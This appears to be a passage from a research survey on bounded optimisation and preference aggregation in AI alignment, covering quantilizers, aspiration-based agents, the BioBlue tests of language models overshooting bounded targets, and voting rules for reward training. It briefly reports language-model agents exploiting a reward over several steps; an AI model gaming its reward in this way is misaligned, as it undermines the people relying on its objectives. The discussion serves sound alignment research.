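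The cap that limits harm also limits success. If only one ordinary attempt in a million solves a hard problem, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 solves it at most once in 10,000 tries. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a survey of safety methods, expects that making agents optimise less in general would significantly reduce performance, and doubts that the benefit would be worth that loss. It is more positive about limiting how far ahead an agent plans during training, and cites an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues in which this prevented language-model agents from exploiting a reward over several steps. The limit on success is a strong objection to using quantilizers for research problems that people rarely solve, but a much weaker one for the email, where even q = 0.1 gives replies close to the best the staff could write.

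### Aiming for a target range

Quantilizers still treat a higher score as better. In a research project called SatisfIA, Jobst Heitzig and others have designed agents that don't. The user gives such an agent a set of acceptable results, called an aspiration, and all results in the set count as equally good. *Aspiration-based designs 2: formal framework, basic algorithm* starts with the simplest case, in which an expected total has to equal a single number. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) allows several quantities at once. One of its examples is buying ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each.

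At each step, the agent does roughly the following:

1. For each possible action, work out which expected totals would still be within reach afterwards.
2. Pick a candidate action freely, for example by safety criteria, and give it a new target that is within reach and as close as possible to the old one.
3. If the new target is off to one side, add other candidates that are off to the opposite side, and choose among them at random so that the average is right.
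4. Carry out the chosen action, see what happens, and adjust the target for the next step.

Dima and colleagues prove that the expected totals end up in the acceptable set if this was possible to begin with and the agent's model of the world is correct.

Suppose the target is 10 apples. One supplier can deliver between 4 and 8, and another between 12 and 16. The agent orders 8 from the first supplier half the time and 12 from the second the other half. The expected number is exactly 10, so the guarantee holds, but the user never gets 10 apples. With more suppliers the agent could avoid this, and Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that keep the results close together.

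The user can also state the target as a probability. Dima and colleagues show how to set a minimum probability for good events and a maximum for bad ones. The user might ask for a 95% chance of receiving 9 to 11 apples and at most a 1% chance of paying more than 11 euros. This is closer to what most people mean by an acceptable result, though the two suppliers in the example couldn't meet it.

An agent with a limited target can still use harmful means to reach it, such as stealing to obtain exactly ten apples. Dima and colleagues therefore use the freedom in the second step to apply general safety criteria. One criterion is how unpredictable the agent could make the world from its new position, and another is how far its behaviour departs from a trusted default. They advise against minimising these quantities completely, because that would bring back the problems of optimisation. The agent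 instead picks at random, with the choice weighted towards actions that do well on the criteria. They also argue that choosing at random among adequate actions is itself a safety measure, because a random choice is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. This is true only if harmful actions make up a small share of the adequate ones.

*Aspiration-based designs 1: informal introduction* does not answer Armstrong's objection. It accepts that an agent might cause others to maximise something on its behalf, but leaves this problem outside the project. A rule against maximising would also have to forbid delegating to maximisers, and such delegation is hard to define for an agent that may hire people or run other software.

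The method is also far from applicable to today's chatbots. The proof covers small worlds where the list of states and the probabilities are known and no state repeats. The project's researchers want people to write the decision rule by hand, which excludes an agent made of a single large neural network. Dima and colleagues report early signs that an agent could learn the quantities it needs when there is only one target.

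### Do language models stop at a bounded goal?

Developers can also tell a language model to keep a quantity within a range. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, would do so over 100 steps. In the simplest task, a level rose or fell at random, and the model chose how much to add at each step. It earned a point for every unit it added, but whenever the level was more than 10 units from the target, it lost 10 points for every unit of distance. The model could see all its past actions and their results. Both models largely succeeded, and they added nothing when the level was already high enough.

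With two such levels to control, both models sometimes pushed one of them far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept the first level within about ten units of its target of 100, but by step 99 the second was almost 11,000 units above its target and the model was adding 325 more at a time. The points for adding units can't justify this, because that step earned 325 points and lost about 110,000.

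In another task, the models divided up to 10 units per step between two goals with diminishing returns, where an even split was best. Both models tended to put everything into one goal. A hint in the instructions about the need for balance helped but did not stop the failures.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models copy patterns in their own earlier actions. This fits the published runs better than their comparison of the models' behaviour to that of a runaway maximiser. In the run that reached 325, the additions to the second level went 15, 20, 25, 30, 35 and so on, with a few interruptions. In one run of the other task, the splits went from 5 and 5 to 4 and 6, then 3 and 7, and eventually settled at 0 and 10. This looks more like continuing a number sequence than trying to get as much as possible. The practical result is the same, but the remedies differ. A shorter record of past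 actions might prevent copying but would do little about a real drive to maximise.

The researchers ran each task ten times per model and picked out examples of failure by hand, without reporting how often failures occurred. Both models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current agents, so the results don't show how a 2026 model would behave. Still, a bounded goal in the instructions didn't guarantee bounded behaviour, even when a model handled the task well for the first 30 steps. If the limit is a simple number, a developer can enforce it outside the model with a few lines of code that reject any action that would exceed it.

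## What is lost when acceptability becomes a ranking?

Each of the five replies to the rainbow question (red, green, violet, brown and pink) is either acceptable or not, so there are 32 possible acceptable sets. There are 120 possible rankings of the same replies. Rankings therefore distinguish more possibilities, but you can't work out the acceptable set from a ranking, because a ranking has no cut-off between acceptable and unacceptable replies. Nor can you work out the ranking from the set, because the set doesn't put the replies in order.

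With three ordered bands (unacceptable, acceptable and good), there are 243 possible records, each showing which answers are acceptable and roughly how those answers rank. In the table, all three rainbow colours are assumed to be in the top band.

| Question | Ranking | Set | Bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is green good enough? | Not recorded | Yes | Yes |
| Is red better than brown? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
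| Is red better than violet? | Yes | Not recorded | No, they count as equal |
| Is brown better than pink? | No | Not recorded | No, they count as equal |

The ranking of colours gives arbitrary answers to the last two questions. With five drafts of an email about a late order, the same kind of answer could be valuable because it might show which draft the shop would most like to send.

### When neither answer is better

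Some pairs of answers are incomparable, meaning that neither answer is better and they are not equally good either. Suppose a new novelist asks for feedback on a chapter, gets one frank reply and one encouraging reply, and finds neither better. The small-improvement test checks whether the replies are equally good by correcting a small mistake in the frank one, so that it is clearly better than before. If the two had been equal, the corrected reply would now be better than the encouraging one. If the novelist still finds neither better, the original replies were not equal.

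A single score cannot represent this result. If neither reply is better, the two must have equal scores, so any correction that improves one reply would put it ahead of the other.

A judge who overlooks small differences, as Rao and Kupper assumed, could produce the same result in one direction, but not in both. Suppose the replies score F and W, their improved versions score F+ and W+, and the judge declares a tie whenever two scores differ by 1 or less. If F+ beats F and W+ beats W, the two gaps add up to more than 2. If F+ ties with W and W+ ties with F, the two gaps add up to at most 2. Both sums equal F+ plus W+ minus F minus W, so the four results can't all hold.

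The test has to use a single person's judgements. If half of a group firmly prefers the frank reply and half the encouraging one, correcting a small mistake in one reply will change hardly any votes, even though nobody found the comparison difficult.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the weightier example of a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. It cites experiments in which people's preferences had gaps of this kind, and suggests that AI systems should represent these gaps, for instance by keeping several scores per option. Suppose the frank reply scores 8 for detail and 4 for encouragement, and the encouraging reply scores 4 and 8. Raising the frank reply's detail to 8.5 improves it, since it gains on one quality and loses on none, but it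 still doesn't beat the encouraging reply.

The drawback of separate scores is that they leave many pairs of answers unranked. If scores were independent, one of two random answers would beat the other on every quality half the time with two qualities, but only 0.2% of the time with ten. A developer would then have little guidance about which answer to reward.

### Parity or vagueness?

Philosophers disagree about what the small-improvement test shows. In *The possibility of parity*, Ruth Chang (2002) discusses choices such as one between a career in accounting and a career in skydiving. She argues that such options are comparable, but by a fourth relation, being "on a par", rather than by one being better, worse or equally good.

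The small-improvement test rules out equality, but Chang also has to show that the careers are comparable. For this she uses the chaining argument. She starts with a skydiving career so dangerous and badly paid that accounting is clearly better, then improves it in tiny steps until it becomes the attractive skydiving career in the original choice. If a tiny step can never turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, the final pair is comparable too.

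On the rival view, "better" is vague, like "bald", and hard cases are borderline cases with no definite answer. This explains the small-improvement result without a fourth relation, because a slight change usually leaves a borderline case borderline. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that the chaining argument exploits vagueness in "comparable". Its tiny steps resemble the old puzzle in which removing one grain never stops a heap of sand from being a heap, so a single grain must be a heap. Chang anticipated this problem and offered a defence, but Elson contends that it covers only one of the two ways vagueness could undermine the argument.

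Elson's objection is strong, because the chaining argument depends on the same kind of step that fails with heaps. But the objection doesn't restore the ranking, because a single score misrepresents the novelist's two replies whether they are on a par or a borderline case.

The dispute may matter more for what a machine should do. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) reports that Chang thinks a machine facing a hard choice should stop and wait for a human. It objects that Chang doesn't specify what kind of AI this covers, and denies that picking arbitrarily is wrong in every hard choice. Stopping makes sense before an irreversible medical treatment, but a chatbot asked for a poem can write one. For a choice such as whether to emigrate, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend that an assistant explain the options and leave the decision to the user.

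A plain acceptable set doesn't record incomparability either. Both replies to the novelist are in the set, just as red and green are, so the two cases look the same.

### What is permitted and what is best

In ethics, people can agree on how to rank acts and still disagree about which ones are acceptable. Suppose someone with a good salary could give nothing, a tenth or half of it to an excellent charity. Many people would rank half above a tenth and a tenth above nothing, yet consider a tenth permissible. Philosophers call the larger gift supererogatory, meaning good but beyond what duty requires. A strict utilitarian, who thinks that only the best available act is right, could accept the same ranking and still call giving a tenth wrong.

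Some of the acts at the top of the ranking may be impermissible. Many people think a surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save five others, even though more people would survive. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a milder case, in which most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories. A developer could let copyright holders veto such stories, no matter how popular they are.

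People's judgements of what is acceptable also don't always follow their rankings. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies how to combine many people's judgements of acceptability, using data from election surveys and from *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI project on contested prompts. In both sources, a person could reject one option and still rate it above another that they accepted. No cut-off in such a person's ranking separates the options they accept from those they reject, so a developer has to ask for both the ranking and the judgements of acceptability.

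### Fifty-five against forty-five

Suppose 100 people compare two answers to a contested question, and 55 prefer X while 45 prefer Y. All 100 accept Y, but the 45 who prefer it find X unacceptable. X wins if we count preferences, but Y wins by 100 to 55 if we count how many people accept each answer.

Suppose a reward model fits these votes, the starting model wrote both answers equally often, and β is 0.1. The best policy then writes X about 88% of the time, so forty-five people usually get an answer they reject, although everybody would have accepted the other answer.

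The same 55–45 vote could also come from groups with very different views:

| What people find acceptable | Accept X | Accept Y |
|---|---|---|
| The 45 reject X | 55 | 100 |
| Everyone accepts both | 100 | 100 |
| The 55 reject Y | 100 | 45 |

In the second case, choosing X does no harm and pleases more people. In the third, X is clearly the better choice. Letting people tick every acceptable answer, like the response sets described earlier, would distinguish the three cases.

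Counting ticks isn't enough by itself, though. A developer who allows any answer that most people accept would allow both X and Y in the first case. Dong and colleagues give three reasons to exclude an answer: too few people accept it, it badly harms a minority, or a clearly better answer exists. For minorities, they propose a rule called the approval-weighted veto core. A group whose members all reject an answer can block it if

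group size / number of people who accept the answer > 1 − share of all answers that the whole group prefers to it.

For X, the left side is 45/55, or 0.82. The group prefers one of the two answers to X, so the right side is 0.5 and the group can block X. A smaller group can block an answer that it ranks near the bottom of a long list. If there were ten answers, ten people who ranked X last could block it even if the other 90 accepted it.

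Dong and colleagues tested such rules on 319 CoVal prompts. People had ranked four AI replies to each prompt and could mark any as unacceptable. On 50 prompts, a simple majority rule allowed a reply that a minority could have blocked if each group's veto power were proportional to its size. Everyone accepted at least one reply on 175 prompts, but on at least 132 of these the majority rule also allowed a reply that somebody had rejected.

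The conflict in the voting example therefore occurs with real chatbot answers, though the exact counts are uncertain. Marking replies as unacceptable was optional, so some people may have left bad replies unmarked. Also, allowing a reply that one person rejects is not always a mistake, particularly if that person misread it.

### Hidden groups and the Borda count

In the voting example, the reward model receives the votes but not the group each voter belongs to. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. In their example, a company trains a college-advice chatbot on feedback from mostly well-off students, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of students lose 1 point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 100.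 Mentioning it raises the average benefit by 19.2 points, but students would vote 80 to 20 for the answer that leaves it out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers:

B(a) = average over the other answers b of P(a chosen over b).

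In the proof, once training has minimised the penalty, each answer's average predicted win rate must equal its average actual win rate, because otherwise changing its score would reduce the penalty further. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate against the same opponents, so the scores rank the answers in the same order as their Borda counts. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, an equal chance of drawing each pair, and a separate score for every answer.

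The Borda count picks X, the majority's choice, when there are only two answers, but with more, the result depends on which other answers are in the pool. Suppose the model also writes a slightly clumsier copy of X or Y, and everyone ranks the copy just below the original.

| Answers in the pool | Borda count of X | Borda count of Y |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 55% | 45% |
| X, Y and a clumsier Y | 55% | 72.5% |
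| X, Y and a clumsier X | 77.5% | 45% |

Adding the clumsier Y makes Y the winner, even though nobody changed their mind about X or Y. The acceptability counts stay at 55 and 100. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that language models constantly produce near-copies by paraphrasing themselves. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that are close to many others in the pool, though someone still has to decide when two answers count as close.

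Halpern and colleagues also point out that the Borda count tends to favour answers that are broadly acceptable over answers that a narrow majority loves. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) treats this as a fault. In its example, two people rank red first, green second and blue last, while three rank blue first, red second and green last. Counting wins over both other colours, red beats blue by 7 to 6, although most people put blue first. The rankings don't show whether the other two people find blue acceptable. If they do, the paper's criticism is fair, but if they don't and nobody objects to red, red is the better compromise.

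Not all preference training is a Borda count, and developers can change the voting rule without intending to. If they reduce the votes on each pair to a majority label before training, training ranks answers by how many pairwise majority votes they win. X then beats both Y and the clumsier version of Y, and the compromise loses again. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that training also follows pairwise majorities when a single person labels each comparison.

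The Pell Grant problem remains under any of these rules. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank answers correctly by average benefit from such comparisons alone. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves a limit on how bad the result can be if people choose as Bradley-Terry assumes and each person's benefit runs from 0 to 1. If people pick a perfect answer over a worthless one 73% of the time, the best answer has at most 1.17 times the average benefit of the Borda winner. If they do so 99.3% of the time, the limit rises to 6.4 times. More consistent choices raise the limit because they reveal less about how much each person cares.

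Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person can't show whether a group is indifferent or divided, but two can be enough under some assumptions about how preferences are structured.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested a real dataset in which raters had chosen the more helpful answer in one half and the less harmful answer in the other. They gave reward models pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to trick a chatbot. A model trained only on the harmlessness half preferred the harmful reply in 3.7% of pairs, compared with 52.4% for one trained only on the helpfulness half and 25.1% for one trained on both. Mixing the two standards allowed a reply's helpfulness to offset its harm in the model's scoring.

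The researchers tried to reduce this by training a model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer, then judging the answer by a score near the bottom of its range. This method ranked the harmful reply higher in 13.4% of pairs. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. Judging answers by their least favourable scores is a reasonable way to protect people who object strongly.

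### Standards instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that developers should stop treating preferences as the goal. They argue that a rater who picks the less harmful of two answers is usually making a "goodness-of-a-kind" judgement, which applies a standard rather than reporting a personal wish. On this view, comparisons are evidence about what makes a good assistant, and the people affected should negotiate the standard. A majority can also be wrong about a standard. If most raters don't notice an antisemitic trope, more votes from similar raters won't correct the error.

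Later work develops the criticism. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that current methods treat preferences as uniform and unchanging, even in frameworks meant to respect many values. In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), Ghafouri and colleagues propose a minimum set of properties that every system must have, with room for different values beyond it. They accept that this minimum would overrule many preferences people actually hold.

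People disagree about standards too. If negotiation doesn't end in agreement, someone still has to combine the remaining views, which is what voting rules are for. Dong and colleagues make this point about citizens' assemblies on consent, and suggest using their rules after discussion, not in place of it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right that a comparison is only evidence about a standard, but that doesn't remove the need to choose a voting rule.

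### The case against sets

Scoring answers as simply acceptable or not has serious drawbacks too. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2026), which tests whether models respond to what users want rather than how they word it, points out that such scoring discards information about how a model's answers are spread within the acceptable set and how its failures deviate from it. Two models could have the same success rate even if one gives nearly the same answer every time and the other switches between quite different ones.

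Suppose any estimate from 20 to 60 minutes is acceptable for a journey. One model always answers 35, while another answers 20 half the time and 60 the other half. Both score 100%, but the second would frustrate someone planning a day. If the task were to name a colour of the rainbow, the same variety would be harmless or even welcome. Unacceptable answers also differ in how wrong they are, yet 65 minutes and 65 hours both score zero. Kunievsky and Evans suggest partial credit when such differences matter.

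Treating acceptable answers as a set also removes the reward for improvement. If two systems write only acceptable emails, a pass-or-fail test gives both full marks, even if customers much prefer one of them. The company behind the better system could switch to a cheaper model that barely passes without lowering its score. This may be sensible for order confirmations. But an excellent medical explanation or legal draft is much more valuable than a barely acceptable one, and a pass-or-fail test gives developers no reason to improve answers that already pass.

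Comparisons also cancel out differences in how strict raters are, thanks to the same property that prevents them from setting a threshold. A lenient rater and a strict one may rank five answers identically, yet one accepts four of them and the other accepts one. If lenient people rate one answer and strict people rate another, a count of acceptability will favour the first because of who rated it. Comparisons avoid this because each rater judges both answers.

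Whoever sets the threshold for acceptable answers also gains power. Requiring 50% acceptance might allow answers X and Y, while requiring 60% allows only Y, though nobody's opinion has changed. If the company that builds a chatbot sets the threshold, it can settle a controversial question without appearing to take a side. Ranking the answers only hides this choice, because a developer who trains on the ranking still decides how strongly to favour the top answers. But a set of acceptable answers depends far more on a single number, which is a good reason to publish that number and who chose it.

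Voters can also change the result by misreporting what they find acceptable. If the 55 people who prefer X falsely declared Y unacceptable, X would win by 55 to 45. Borda counts also give people reasons to misreport, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note, but calling a rival answer unacceptable is an especially simple tactic. Dong and colleagues assume that people are honest and leave this problem to later work. Under their veto rule, the false reports would let each side block the other's answer, so the chatbot would have to find a third answer or decline.
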